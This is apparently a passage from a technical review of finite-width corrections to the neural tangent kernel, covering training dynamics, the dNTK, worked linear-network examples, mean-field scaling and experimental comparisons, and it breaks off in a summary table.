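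An exact result shows where first order stops being accurate. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, let the depth and width of a ReLU network go to infinity together, with L/n → λ. At criticality and for a fixed input dimension, they find

E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² → (e^(5λ)/2λ) [1 − (1 − e^(−4λ))/(4λ)].

For small λ this is 1 + (11/3)λ + …, which agrees with the result from the tensors. At λ = 0.1 the relative variance is 0.45, compared with 0.37 at first order, and at λ = 1 it is 55, compared with 3.7. Hanin and Nica earlier bounded the same ratio above and below by constants times e^(5L/n). This is consistent with the theorem on criticality, because each order in 1/n grows only as a power of depth even though the sum of all orders is exponential in L/n.

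Changing C_W does not reduce this scatter in a ReLU network without biases, since it multiplies the NTK of every network by the same factor. Seleznova and Kutyniok find that the relative variance tends to zero when C_W is below 2, but their networks have trainable biases. In a deep network with C_W < 2, the gradients of the weights shrink toward zero, and the NTK comes mostly from the gradients of the last few biases, which hardly vary between networks. Seleznova and Kutyniok's formulas matched averages over 500 networks per setting at widths of 100, 200 and 500.

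### Numerical tests

Guillen and colleagues solved the first-order recursions for four different inputs and compared the solutions with sampled networks. They used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, at C_W ≈ 1.983 and looked at the fourth layer of preactivations for widths up to 220. They averaged the kernel over 10⁶ networks and the NTK over 10⁵. The first-order predictions followed both averages closely from a width of about 20, at which the infinite-width values were still visibly off.

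The fourth layer has three hidden layers before it, so L/n is 0.15 at a width of 20. The threshold of 20 is therefore specific to shallow networks. The size of the inputs also matters, because GELU resembles ReLU for large signals and a linear function for small ones. Guillen and colleagues rescaled the inputs by 0.53 to make the corrections at equal inputs easier to see.

An error in a small correction is hard to see in a graph of the whole NTK, so they also subtracted the infinite-width value and multiplied the difference by n. The result approached the predicted coefficient as the width increased, although the multiplication magnified the sampling noise. The estimates of V, D, F, A and B also converged to their predicted values.

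In a stability test on ReLU networks of width 200, the NTK averaged over 1,000 networks grew linearly with depth through 30 layers at C_W = 2. It grew exponentially above that value and decayed exponentially below it. The NTK between two different inputs also grew linearly at C_W = 2. For inputs of equal length, the infinite-width recursion gives it a quarter of the single-input slope at large depth, because the angle between the inputs falls as 3π/ℓ, which makes C_W⟨σ′σ′⟩ equal to 1 − 3/ℓ instead of 1.

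At C_W = 2, the sampled A, B, D and F grew as powers of depth. This supports the theorem at first order but is a weak test of higher orders. Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula gives a relative variance of the NTK of 0.75 at L/n = 0.15, compared with 0.55 at first order. Between layers 15 and 30, the higher orders raise the apparent power of depth in the variance by only about 0.2, which is easy to miss in a fit.

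The test of the ReLU average used 5 million networks with four layers. When the two inputs were equal, the average NTK matched its infinite-width value to within sampling error at every width tested. When the inputs differed, it deviated clearly from that value, by less as the width increased. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative signals, behaved the same way. The linear function showed no deviation for equal or different inputs, while GELU showed a deviation in both cases.

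### Cost and scope

Solving the recursions for a general activation function requires many numerical integrals. For example, the first term of F for four inputs is C_W²⟨σ₁σ₂σ₃′σ₄′⟩Θ₃₄, an average over four correlated Gaussian variables. Guillen and colleagues found that a direct implementation required too much computation at reasonable precision. Their program first simplifies the formulas symbolically and removes terms that vanish. It then drops any variable that an integrand does not depend on, which turns most of the four-dimensional integrals into lower-dimensional ones. Symmetries also reduce the work, since with four inputs V has 256 entries but only 55 distinct ones.

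With these savings, a laptop can compute each tensor in a few minutes to an hour for networks of at most five layers. The implementation is, to its authors' knowledge, the first for several inputs. Even so, the fourth-power growth in the number of entries makes it infeasible to compute the full tensors for a realistic training set.

The calculations cover fully connected networks without biases, at initialisation. Guillen and colleagues expect the method to extend to other architectures with modified rules, and see no conceptual obstacle. They also state as a theorem that the rules hold to all orders in 1/n, once one adds tensors with more lines. In the proof, they argue that the cubic vertices stay the same at every order, and for one tensor checked at order 1/n², the rules agreed with direct calculation. However, in discussing limitations, they say only that they "expect" the extension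 to capture all orders, and they leave a full analysis of the larger tensors to later work.

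## How training changes the function at first order in 1/width

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that exact training dynamics and convergence guarantees are possible in the infinite-width limit because the NTK is fixed. At finite width, the NTK changes during training, so describing how the output evolves also requires an equation for the NTK.

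### A chain of equations

Under gradient flow on half the squared error, any quantity Q that depends on the parameters changes at the rate

dQ/dt = −Σ_x′ [Σ_μ (∂Q/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ)] (f(x′) − y′).

If Q is the output, the square bracket is the NTK. If Q is the NTK, the bracket is a new quantity that depends on three inputs, and its own rate of change involves a quantity that depends on four. Dyer and Gur-Ari define the whole family by O₁ = f and

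O_s(x₁, …, x_s) = Σ_μ (∂O_{s−1}(x₁, …, x_{s−1})/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x_s)/∂θ_μ),

so that O₂ = Θ. Every member then obeys

dO_s/dt = −Σ_x′ O_{s+1}(x₁, …, x_s, x′)(f(x′) − y′).

The chain is exact but infinite, and counting powers of width shows where to truncate it. O_s contains s factors linked by derivatives into a single cluster, so by the cluster-graph rule O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n, and O₅ and O₆ are of order 1/n². The rate of change of O₄ involves O₅, so at first order O₄ keeps its initial value. The chain can't be truncated at O₃, because O₄ is of the same order and changes O₃ substantially during training.

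We can now solve the equations from the top down. Let Δ(t) = e^(−tΘ₀)(f₀ − y) be the error on the training set at infinite width, where Θ₀ and f₀ are the initial NTK and output. Dyer and Gur-Ari's result for the change in the NTK is

Θ₁(x₁, x₂; t) = −∫₀ᵗ dt′ Σ_x O₃(x₁, x₂, x) Δ(x; t′) + ∫₀ᵗ dt′ ∫₀^t′ dt″ Σ_x,x′ O₄(x₁, x₂, x, x′) Δ(x; t′) Δ(x′; t″),

and the corrected output on the training set is

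f(t) = y + e^(−tΘ₀) [1 − ∫₀ᵗ dt′ e^(t′Θ₀) Θ₁(t′) e^(−t′Θ₀)] (f₀ − y).

O₃ and O₄ take their initial values here, so the formulas predict the training of one particular network from derivatives measured before it starts.

As the errors vanish, Θ₁ settles at a constant, and the remaining error decays with the fixed kernel Θ₀ + Θ₁. The constant depends strongly on the eigenvalues λ of Θ₀. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors over the training set that decays at its own rate λ, and the O₄ term contains the factor 1/(λ_i(λ_i + λ_j)). A pattern the network learns slowly acts on the NTK for longer, so it can change the NTK more, unless O₄ is small for that pattern.

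Dyer and Gur-Ari compared the formulas with networks trained on two classes of MNIST digits, using ten images per class and smooth activation functions. They tracked the output for one image and one randomly chosen element of the NTK in single training runs. The predicted curves matched the measured ones closely for wide networks and reasonably well at modest widths. In a larger test, with 1,000 images per class and 100 initialisations, the mean change in the NTK fell as 1/n. Single runs are a demanding test because errors cannot average out, but they do not show whether the correction improves predictions for new digits.

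### What is proved about the chain

The derivation above relies on the cluster-graph rule, which is a conjecture for deep nonlinear networks, and on exchanging a Taylor series in time with the large-width limit. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived the same chain at about the same time and proved bounds without either assumption. The bounds require an activation function with bounded derivatives, such as tanh, and training inputs for which every small subset is linearly independent.

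The NTK changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/n, up to logarithms. The constant term comes from the initial value of O₃, and the term linear in t comes from the growth in O₃ that O₄ causes. The bound holds until a time that approaches √n as one controls more derivatives of the activation function.

They also prove that freezing O_p, for even p, cuts off the chain with an error of order n^(−p/2) in the output at a fixed time. Freezing O₄ therefore leaves an error of order 1/n², as Dyer and Gur-Ari assumed.

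However, the conditions are far from those used in practice. To guarantee that training reaches a small error within the time the bounds cover, the width must exceed a constant times (N/λ)³, again up to logarithms, where N is the number of training examples and λ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK. With N = 1,000 and λ = 1, the width must exceed a billion times the constant. Huang and Yau also treat the depth as a constant, so their bounds do not show how the error depends on L/n.

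### A network that can be solved exactly

Take again the linear network with one hidden layer, f = (1/√n) Σ v_j u_j, trained on the single input x = 1 with target y. Differentiating Θ = (1/n) Σ (u_j² + v_j²) gives

O₃ = 4f/n and O₄ = 4Θ/n.

The next two members are O₅ = 16f/n² and O₆ = 16Θ/n², as the power counting requires. The first two equations of the chain are

df/dt = −Θ(f − y), dΘ/dt = −4f(f − y)/n.

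Dividing the second by the first gives Θ dΘ = (4/n) f df, so Θ² − 4f²/n stays constant during training. Training ends at f = y, and the final NTK is therefore

Θ = √(Θ₀² + 4(y² − f₀²)/n).

To compare this with the first-order formula, choose a network that starts with f₀ = 0 and Θ₀ = 2. O₃ is then zero at the start, and O₄ = 8/n. The double integral gives a final change of O₄y²/(2Θ₀²) = y²/n. One can also freeze O₄ and solve the truncated chain without expanding the solution any further. The final NTK at n = 100 is:

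| Target y | Exact | First order | Chain with O₄ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00998 | 2.01 | 2.00997 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 3.0 | 2.78 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 6.0 | 4.16 |

For y = 1, the first-order result is almost exact. For y = 10, it overestimates the change in the NTK by a fifth at the same width. The exact result is 2√(1 + y²/n), so the expansion is in powers of y²/n. The series converges only up to y²/n = 1, which is the value at y = 10. For y = 20, the successive approximations are 2, 6, 2 and 10, and further terms make them worse. The accuracy of the expansion therefore depends on the size of the target as well as the width. The frozen chain does much better here because it includes the faster learning caused by the growing NTK, which reduces the error sooner and slows the NTK's further growth.

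The output during training shows a similar pattern. At t = 1 and y = 10, it is 8.65 at infinite width, 9.07 in the exact solution and 9.16 at first order.

### The dNTK and the ddNTKs

The formulas above take the initial O₃ and O₄ as given, and Dyer and Gur-Ari also adapted them to finite training steps. Roberts and Yaida, in research with Hanin, calculated the statistics of these objects from layer to layer, which shows how their effects grow with depth. They split O₃ and O₄ into simpler parts. The differential of the NTK, or dNTK, combines the second derivative of one output with two gradients:

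dNTK(x₀; x₁, x₂) = Σ_μν (∂²f(x₀)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν)(∂f(x₁)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x₂)/∂θ_ν).

O₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) is the sum of dNTK(x₁; x₂, x₃) and dNTK(x₂; x₁, x₃), because a training step can change either of the two gradients in Θ(x₁, x₂).

Two tensors, the ddNTKs, describe how the dNTK changes. The first combines a third derivative of the output with three gradients, and the second combines two second derivatives with two gradients. For a single input, O₄ is twice the first ddNTK plus four times the second. In the linear example, the dNTK is 2f/n, the first ddNTK is zero and the second is Θ/n.

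A step of gradient descent with learning rate η and error e on a single training input changes the output by

−ηΘe + (η²/2) dNTK e² − (η³/6) ddNTK e³ + …,

where ddNTK is the first of the two. The second enters through the change in the NTK. All these objects are of order 1/n, and the η⁴ term is of order 1/n², so the description is complete at first order.

The average dNTK is zero because it contains an odd number of output weights, but the dNTK is correlated with the output. Two tensors describe this correlation, and four more describe the averages of the ddNTKs. Guillen and colleagues can also obtain these six tensors from their diagrams. Roberts and Yaida find that, at criticality, the effects of the dNTK and the ddNTKs relative to the NTK grow as L/n. Deep networks therefore learn features more strongly than shallow ones of the same width.

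Their solution for linear networks extends the worked example to any depth. Inserting their averages into the formula for Θ₁, again with f₀ = 0, gives a relative change in the NTK of

[L(L + 2)/(3(L + 1))] y²/n,

which is y²/(2n) for one hidden layer and close to (L/3)y²/n for many. At n = 100 and y = 1, the NTK grows by 0.5 per cent with one hidden layer and by 3.6 per cent with ten.

For tanh at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, the same calculation without biases gives a relative change in the NTK of −(1/12)(L/n)(y²/K) at large depth. The NTK now shrinks because fitting a large target pushes neurons onto the flatter parts of tanh. The target also has a larger effect, since the output variance K falls as 1/(2L). With L = 10, n = 100 and y = 1, the predicted change is −17 per cent. If the target were as large as a typical initial output, the change would be −0.8 per cent. Roberts and Yaida recommend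 rescaling either the outputs or the targets to remove this dependence on depth when comparing networks.

### Regression with features that move

A change in the NTK need not change the function that the network learns. In the worked example, f(x) = x f(1), so every trained network computes the function yx, however its NTK changes. The change in the NTK becomes visible in the learned function once the input space has a second direction.

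Give the linear network two-dimensional inputs, and train it on (1, 0) with target y. Suppose that its output at the test input (0, 1) starts at some value c, and that the NTK between the two inputs starts at zero. As before, the training input starts with f₀ = 0 and Θ₀ = 2. At infinite width, training leaves the test output at c. At finite width, training aligns the output weights with the hidden activity that the training input produces. This activity then begins to overlap with that of the test input, and the NTK between the two inputs grows to about cy/(2n). The final test output is

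c √[(1 + √(1 + y²/n))/2] = c (1 + y²/(8n) + …).

For n = 100 and y = 10, it is 1.099c, and first order gives 1.125c.

Roberts and Yaida explain such changes with a minimal model, in which the output depends on the parameters w_j through

f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x) + ½ Σ_jk w_j w_k ψ_jk(x).

The φ_j are fixed features, and the ψ_jk, called meta features, are small. Without the ψ_jk term, the model is linear regression. With it, the derivative of the output with respect to w_j is φ_j(x) + Σ_k w_k ψ_jk(x). This derivative acts as a feature that changes as the parameters fit the data. For a neural network, w is the change in the parameters from their initial values, the φ_j are the first derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and the ψ_jk are the second derivatives.

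At infinite width, a trained network whose initial output is zero predicts

f(x) = Σ k(x, x₁) (k⁻¹)(x₁, x₂) y₂,

summed over the training inputs x₁ and x₂. The kernel k measures the similarity between inputs, and k⁻¹ is the inverse of its matrix on the training set. This is kernel regression, and the prediction is linear in the targets. Roberts and Yaida's "nearly-kernel" prediction has the same form, but replaces k by the average of the initial and the trained kernel. The trained kernel depends on the targets, so the prediction now contains terms quadratic in them.

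The example with two inputs follows this rule. The NTK between the two inputs, averaged over its initial and final values, is cy/(4n). Dividing by Θ₀ = 2 and multiplying by y gives the first-order change in the test output, cy²/(8n).

The minimal model leaves out the ddNTKs, which let the meta features change as well. Including them requires a model cubic in the parameters. In a network with several outputs, finite width also makes the prediction for one output depend on the training targets of the others, whereas at infinite width it depends only on its own targets.

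### The path of the optimiser

At order 1/n, the function that a fully trained network computes begins to depend on the training algorithm. If we train the network with two inputs by a single gradient step with learning rate ½ instead of gradient flow, it still reaches the target exactly. But the test output remains c, because the step uses only the initial NTK between the two inputs, which is zero. Under gradient flow, the test output becomes 1.099c when y = 10 and n = 100. The final NTK at the training input is 2.5 after the single step and 2.83 after gradient flow.

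Roberts and Yaida solve the general problem for two algorithms. The first takes large steps similar to those of Newton's method. One step would fit the training data exactly at infinite width, but at finite width it leaves an error of order 1/n, partly because each network's NTK differs from the average and partly because the features move during the step. A second step reduces the error to order 1/n². The other algorithm is ordinary gradient descent with many small steps, which ends at slightly different functions from the first. Both solutions have the same form, in which only six tensors, called algorithm projectors, depend on the optimiser.

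This dependence also affects the minimal model. Roberts and Yaida derive an explicit prediction for parameters found by direct optimisation and present the averaged-kernel formula as a shorter way to write it. In the example with two inputs, however, the explicit prediction gives c, which matches the single step, while the averaged-kernel formula gives c(1 + y²/(8n)), which matches gradient flow. The averaged-kernel formula therefore doesn't describe training with every optimiser.

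### Why ReLU falls outside the theory

The solution requires the output to have a Taylor series in the learning rate η, which ReLU networks do not have. Roberts and Yaida show the problem with a single neuron, f = max(0, x + b), that is active at the start. A small training step changes b, and therefore f, in proportion to η. A larger step switches the neuron off, and f then changes by −(x + b) regardless of η, a jump that no expansion in powers of η contains. The failure appears in the formulas as infinite Gaussian averages, such as that of (σ″)².

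They report that a training step changes the NTK of a deep ReLU network by order 1/√n instead of 1/n, but their book leaves out the numerical checks. Dyer and Gur-Ari measured an average initial rate of change for ReLU that fell as 1/n. Both results can be right, because an average over networks at infinitesimal step size can miss the effect of neurons that switch on or off during a finite step. The first-order solution does, however, apply to smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and SWISH.

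### An optimal ratio of depth to width

Depth strengthens feature learning, but it also increases the differences between random networks. Roberts and Yaida conclude that an optimal depth-to-width ratio r* separates the networks their theory describes from those that fluctuate too much. They estimate r* using information theory and find that residual connections raise it.

The argument for an intermediate ratio L/n assumes a critical network and requires more than the leading terms. In a deep linear network, the relative change in the NTK during training is (1/3)(L/n)y² and the relative variance at initialisation is (4/3)L/n. Both are proportional to L/n, so they alone do not determine an intermediate ratio.

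The mutual information between two neurons, which measures how much the value of one reveals about the other, also has no maximum at leading order. For two neurons in the same layer, it is approximately (κ₄/K²)²/8, which is zero at infinite width and grows as (L/n)². Only higher-order terms can produce a maximum, and they become important just where the first-order theory loses accuracy.

The balance also depends on the task. At L/n = 0.1 and y = 1, training changes the NTK of the linear network by about 3 per cent, while the NTKs of different random networks differ by about 37 per cent before training. Doubling the target quadruples the change from training but doesn't affect the initial differences between networks, so a ratio calculated from the architecture alone cannot be best for every set of targets.

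## Comparing the expansion with trained networks

First-order theory assumes that training moves a wide network only slightly away from its infinite-width solution. Whether this holds for a particular network depends on its width and depth, the size of the targets, the amount of data, and how the weights and learning rates are scaled. The surest way to check is to train the network at several widths.

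### A test by changing the width

When the linear network with one hidden layer starts from f₀ = 0 and Θ₀ = 2, as before, and is trained on a target of 10, its final NTK is 2√(1 + 100/n). The infinite-width prediction is 2, and the first-order prediction is 2 + 100/n.

| Width n | Final NTK | Error of the infinite-width value | Error of first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.828 | 0.828 | 0.172 |
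| 200 | 2.449 | 0.449 | 0.051 |
| 400 | 2.236 | 0.236 | 0.014 |

Doubling the width roughly halves the error of the infinite-width value and divides the error that remains after the first-order correction by almost four. One can test for the same pattern in a real network by varying the width while keeping the depth, the data and the training time fixed. If the NTK changes by the same fraction during training at every width, a correction of order 1/n cannot describe the change, and the expansion starts from the wrong limit.

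The comparison needs several random initialisations at each width, because finite width shifts the average output and also scatters individual networks' outputs around it. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduces the scatter and leaves the shift. Comparing outputs at individual test inputs is also better than comparing error rates, since two different functions can have the same error rate.

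### Trained networks and the infinite-width limit

Most published comparisons test only the infinite-width prediction. In an early comparison by Lee and colleagues, the Gaussian process slightly outperformed trained fully connected networks. In a larger study on CIFAR-10, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), wider networks did better in some settings and worse in others.

*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) measured how much the NTK of ReLU and tanh networks changes during training. The relative change was small at every depth when C_W was below the edge of chaos, but above the edge it was large and grew with depth. The networks below the edge followed the theory but were of limited use, because their gradients vanish and they soon become untrainable as layers are added.

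*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) compared a three-layer network of width 128, a common choice for regression, with its infinite-width limit. The two made very different predictions, and making the network ten times wider did not bring them much closer. The network's depth-to-width ratio L/n is only about 0.02, so a small L/n does not guarantee that the infinite-width solution is accurate after training.

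Wenger and colleagues also tested a condition under which an optimiser called natural gradient descent provably converges fast. The condition requires the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters to stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the initial weights. A network with one hidden layer and 16 training points violated it even at a width of ten million, and a ten-layer convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed it by many orders of magnitude. These results are weaker evidence against the kernel description than they appear, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence, and it was checked at random points around the initial weights, not at the weights that training reaches. The theory they cite also guarantees only a slow improvement with width, as n^(−1/6), so making a layer 20,000 times wider guarantees an improvement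 of only about a factor of five.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, added a layer to a network and to the corresponding NTK, and found that the prediction errors of the two did not change in the same way. Regression with the kernel K, which does not account for training, was about as accurate as regression with the NTK.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) shows how much training can change a kernel. A network trained to predict a critical temperature of materials had an error of 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the network's NTK after training and 21.7 kelvin with its NTK at initialisation. The trained kernel thus contains most of what the network learned, while the initial kernel contains little of it. The experiment does not show whether the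 change in the kernel shrinks with width, and the trained kernel already contains information from the training targets. A direct test of first-order theory would repeat the regression with the average of the two kernels, following Roberts and Yaida's formula.

### Tests of the first-order theory

None of these experiments compares a trained network with a first-order prediction. Such comparisons are rare, partly because the tensors are too large to compute for realistic training sets. Dyer and Gur-Ari's formulas tracked individual training runs on 20 MNIST images. Guillen and colleagues cite the deviations found by Wenger and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues as a reason to compute corrections, but they tested their own predictions only on untrained networks.

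Other tests concern the recommended settings, not the corrections. In *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, small networks learned to predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei from two numbers. With stochastic gradient descent, they behaved as the theory predicts and performed best at the critical C_W and C_b. With an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, they did somewhat better than this without tuning, and the predicted pattern was hard to see. Caesar's 1/n correction to C_W likewise had no detectable effect on accuracy.

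### Features that change at infinite width

All the expansions so far start from a limit in which the features stand still. This comes from the factor 1/√n in front of the output, and a different factor gives a different limit. In the mean-field scaling, the linear network becomes

f = (1/(γn)) Σ_j v_j u_j,

and the learning rate is larger by a factor γ²n. The number γ sets the strength of feature learning (it has nothing to do with the γ of residual connections). Under gradient flow, u_j now changes at the rate −γ(f − y)v_j. Each neuron therefore moves by an amount that does not shrink with the width.

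If we include the larger learning rate in Θ, the two training equations are

df/dt = −Θ(f − y), dΘ/dt = −4γ²f(f − y).

If training starts from f₀ = 0 and Θ₀ = 2, the final NTK is 2√(1 + γ²y²). Setting γ = 1/√n recovers the earlier result. With γ = 1 and y = 1, the NTK grows by 41 per cent at every width, as it does in the old scaling at n = 100 and y = 10. The first-order theory of training is an expansion in γ²y² here, so widening the network at fixed γ does not improve it. The series converges only up to γ²y² = 1.

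The maximal-update parametrisation, or µP, extends this scaling to other architectures, including transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) explains that Yang and Hu derived it in 2021 by looking for the largest weight updates that stay bounded as the width grows. Dynamical mean-field theory, a set of equations derived with methods from physics, describes the infinite-width limit by following the distribution of a typical neuron's preactivation through training. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) summarises tests in which the theory's predicted losses and kernels matched those of deep linear networks and wide convolutional networks trained on two classes of CIFAR images.

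### What 1/n measures in the new limit

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, expand about this limit in 1/n at fixed γ, so feature learning can be strong even at infinite width. The leading corrections describe how individual networks scatter around the evolving infinite-width solution and how their average departs from it.

In the linear example, averaging over the random initial weights gives a final NTK with

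mean 2√(1 + γ²y²) − 1/[n(1 + γ²y²)^(3/2)] and variance 4/[n(1 + γ²y²)],

to first order in 1/n. At n = 100 and γ = y = 1, the infinite-width value is 2.83, the shift in the mean is −0.004, and the standard deviation is 0.14. At initialisation the standard deviation was 0.20. Training has moved the kernel a long way and at the same time made the networks more alike.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in nonlinear networks. They trained 1,000 tanh networks, each with one hidden layer of width 256, on a single input, and the measured variances agreed closely with their theory. The variance of the output at the training input first rose and then vanished as every network fitted the target. The variance at a test input remained, but it was smaller when γ was larger. In a deeper linear network, strong feature learning could temporarily increase the variance, although the final NTK still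 varied less relative to its mean.

More data makes the corrections larger. In a linear network with one hidden layer of width n and N uncorrelated training inputs, each of the N errors fluctuates by its own amount, so the total variance is of order N/n, while the shift in the average stays of order 1/n. The leading approximation fails when N is comparable to n. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) finds that in linear networks trained on fresh data, finite-width effects depend on the number of examples seen so far divided by n, and on the input dimension divided by n.

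For a more realistic test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly, even when the outputs of all eight were averaged. The fitted learning speed changed in proportion to 1/n for wide networks, but below about 100 channels a 1/n² term became visible. Rescaling time by this speed made the training curves of the averaged networks coincide. On a smaller subset of the images, the 1/n term was enough, which fits the expectation that higher-order terms matter more with more data.

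The full calculation is infeasible for such networks because it requires inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows as (NT)⁴, where N is the number of examples and T is the number of time steps. With 100 examples and 100 steps, the matrix has on the order of 10¹⁶ entries. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore checks only a power of n, not a calculated coefficient.

### Image networks and transformers

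In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) asked how wide a µP network must be before further widening hardly changes it. For residual convolutional networks, about 128 channels were enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images. Four passes through the larger photographs of ImageNet required about 512. Transformers trained on the Wikitext-103 collection of articles needed a width of around 4,000. Beyond these widths, the networks had similar losses, predictions on individual test inputs, and hidden representations.

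At a width of 128, the CIFAR-5m networks had seen about 40,000 images per channel. Based on the linear models with unstructured data, one would expect large finite-width effects at this ratio, so their criterion does not apply directly to real images. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the number of examples.

These experiments also show that networks can be strongly non-Gaussian for reasons other than finite width. The preactivations in the last block of the CIFAR-5m networks were nearly Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, with almost the same distribution at every width. An expansion around a Gaussian would have to produce this non-Gaussianity from terms that vanish as n grows.

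Vyas and colleagues found that on ImageNet and on text, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind. Part of the gap came from variance between networks, which could be removed by averaging several of them. Most of it came from a shift in the networks' average output, so a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. Calculating only the variance would therefore miss the larger effect. When training repeated the same data many times, the training loss still changed with width even at the largest widths, although the test loss had settled.

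More recent work on transformers uses the limit to choose learning rates. If networks of different widths approach a common limit, the best learning rate for a narrow network should be nearly the best for a wide one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* tested this with 12-layer models of several widths, each trained on about 21 billion tokens (pieces of text). The best learning rate changed with width in the original normalised transformer, but a modified scaling kept it essentially the same without reducing performance. Researchers still disagree about whether learning rates also carry over between networks of different depth.

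*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) relates this to finite-width corrections. It compares two gaps between width n and infinite width, one in the best achievable loss and the other in the best learning rate. The loss is flat near its minimum, so a learning-rate error of size b raises it by only about b². Transfer can therefore work well while the networks are still some way from the limit. Successful transfer is good evidence that a useful limit exists, but it does not test the coefficient of 1/n. None of these transformer experiments compares a trained model with a calculated first-order correction.

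### The Bayesian posterior

The first-order theory is simpler for Bayesian inference because the posterior does not depend on an optimiser. The posterior is the distribution of random networks reweighted by their fit to the data. In *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021) calculate how conditioning on the data changes the average features.

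If we fix the hidden layers, the output is Gaussian, so we can write down the probability of the training targets given those layers. The posterior weights each set of hidden layers by this probability. To first order, the average of any hidden-layer quantity therefore shifts by its covariance with the logarithm of the probability. This covariance, which is of order 1/n, involves only the statistics of untrained networks, so the recursions and diagrams for preactivations apply.

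In the linear network with one hidden layer and a single input x = 1, the hidden kernel S = (1/n) Σ u_j² has mean 1 and variance 2/n before training. The log-probability of the target is −½ ln S − y²/(2S), up to a constant, and its slope at S = 1 is (y² − 1)/2. Multiplying this slope by the variance gives the Bayesian shift in S, (y² − 1)/n, so the features grow if |y| > 1 and shrink if |y| < 1. Under gradient flow, the average shift is (y² − 1)/(2n), since u and v contribute equally to the change in Θ. The Bayesian result has the same sign and power of n but twice the coefficient, so one cannot substitute it for the result of ordinary training.

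For deep linear networks with C_W = 1 and noise-free data, the kernel of layer ℓ on the training set becomes

G_x + (n_out/n₁ + … + n_out/n_ℓ)(G_y − G_x).

Here G_x and G_y contain the similarities between the inputs and between the targets, n_out is the number of outputs, and n₁, n₂, … are the layer widths. The hidden layers move part of the way from the input similarities towards the target similarities. With one output and hidden widths of 1,000, 10 and 1,000, they move 0.1, 10.1 and 10.2 per cent of the way. A narrow layer makes all later layers learn features, however wide they are.

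Zavatone-Veth and colleagues checked these formulas by Langevin sampling, a form of gradient descent with added noise that samples from the posterior. Using 5,000 MNIST images, they found close agreement with the prediction for linear networks with two hidden layers, apart from slight deviations at small widths. Linear convolutional networks also agreed closely. For ReLU networks with three hidden layers they could not calculate the coefficient, but the deviation fell as 1/n, and a narrow layer had the predicted effect. They present the general formula as a conjecture because they have no bound on the remaining terms. Later, *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) treated finite width in a Bayesian network with one hidden layer as a quartic term added to a Gaussian theory, much as Yaida, and Halverson and colleagues, did for untrained networks.

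### A series in training time

Another way to describe large changes is to sum a series to all orders. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* expands the average loss in powers of the training time and keeps the leading terms for large models. The models approximate a tensor, a table of numbers with ν indices that each run from 1 to p, by a sum of H products of trainable factors. For ν = 2, the tensor is a matrix and the model is a linear network with one hidden layer of width H.

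Each further time derivative merges two diagrams by removing a line from each and joining the loose ends. Wick's theorem then pairs the remaining lines, and every term becomes a number times powers of p, H and the initial weight variance σ². The exponents of the terms that can dominate form a polygon whose sides and corners correspond to different learning regimes.

For matrices, features stay fixed if Hσ² grows without limit and change if it stays finite. This agrees with the two scalings of the linear network. Absorbing the factor 1/√n into the weights gives σ² = 1/√n, so Hσ² = √n. Absorbing 1/n instead gives σ² = 1/n, so Hσ² = 1.

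To sum the series, the method turns the recurrence between coefficients into a partial differential equation. For a symmetric matrix model, f = UᵀU, that learns the identity matrix, we can check the outcome directly. At a learning rate of 1, each eigenvalue m of f obeys

dm/dt = 4m(1 − m).

An eigenvalue that starts near zero grows exponentially and then levels off at 1. Starting from m = ½, the power series in t converges only up to t = π/4, but the solution exists at all times. If H is less than p, then p − H eigenvalues stay at zero, and each adds ½ to the final loss. The summed series gives the same final loss, (p − H)/2. It also matched experiments with p = 512 and H = 256, 512 and 1,024 throughout training.

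This model cannot learn with a fixed NTK, because each entry of its NTK is a sum of entries of f itself. For three-index tensors that lack this symmetry and have a target of zero, the method predicts that the loss falls exponentially when H is very large and as t^(−3/2) when H is small. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

So far, explicit solutions exist only for special targets. For symmetric tensors with four indices, the published solution covers gradient ascent but not descent. The paper proposes an extension to deep networks with polynomial activation functions but does not carry it out. It also does not determine when the summation is valid.

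### The dispute over relevance

Supporters of the first-order theory value it because it gives a closed formula for representation learning in finite networks. Some also hope it can identify the functions that a given architecture learns in practice, which are far fewer than those it can represent. Critics reply that the most important kind of feature learning is too strong for a first-order theory to describe. The table lists the main comparisons between first-order predictions and fitted networks.

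| Source | Expansion about | Network and data | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer and Gur-Ari | fixed NTK | smooth activations, 20 MNIST images | modest to large | single runs followed closely when wide |
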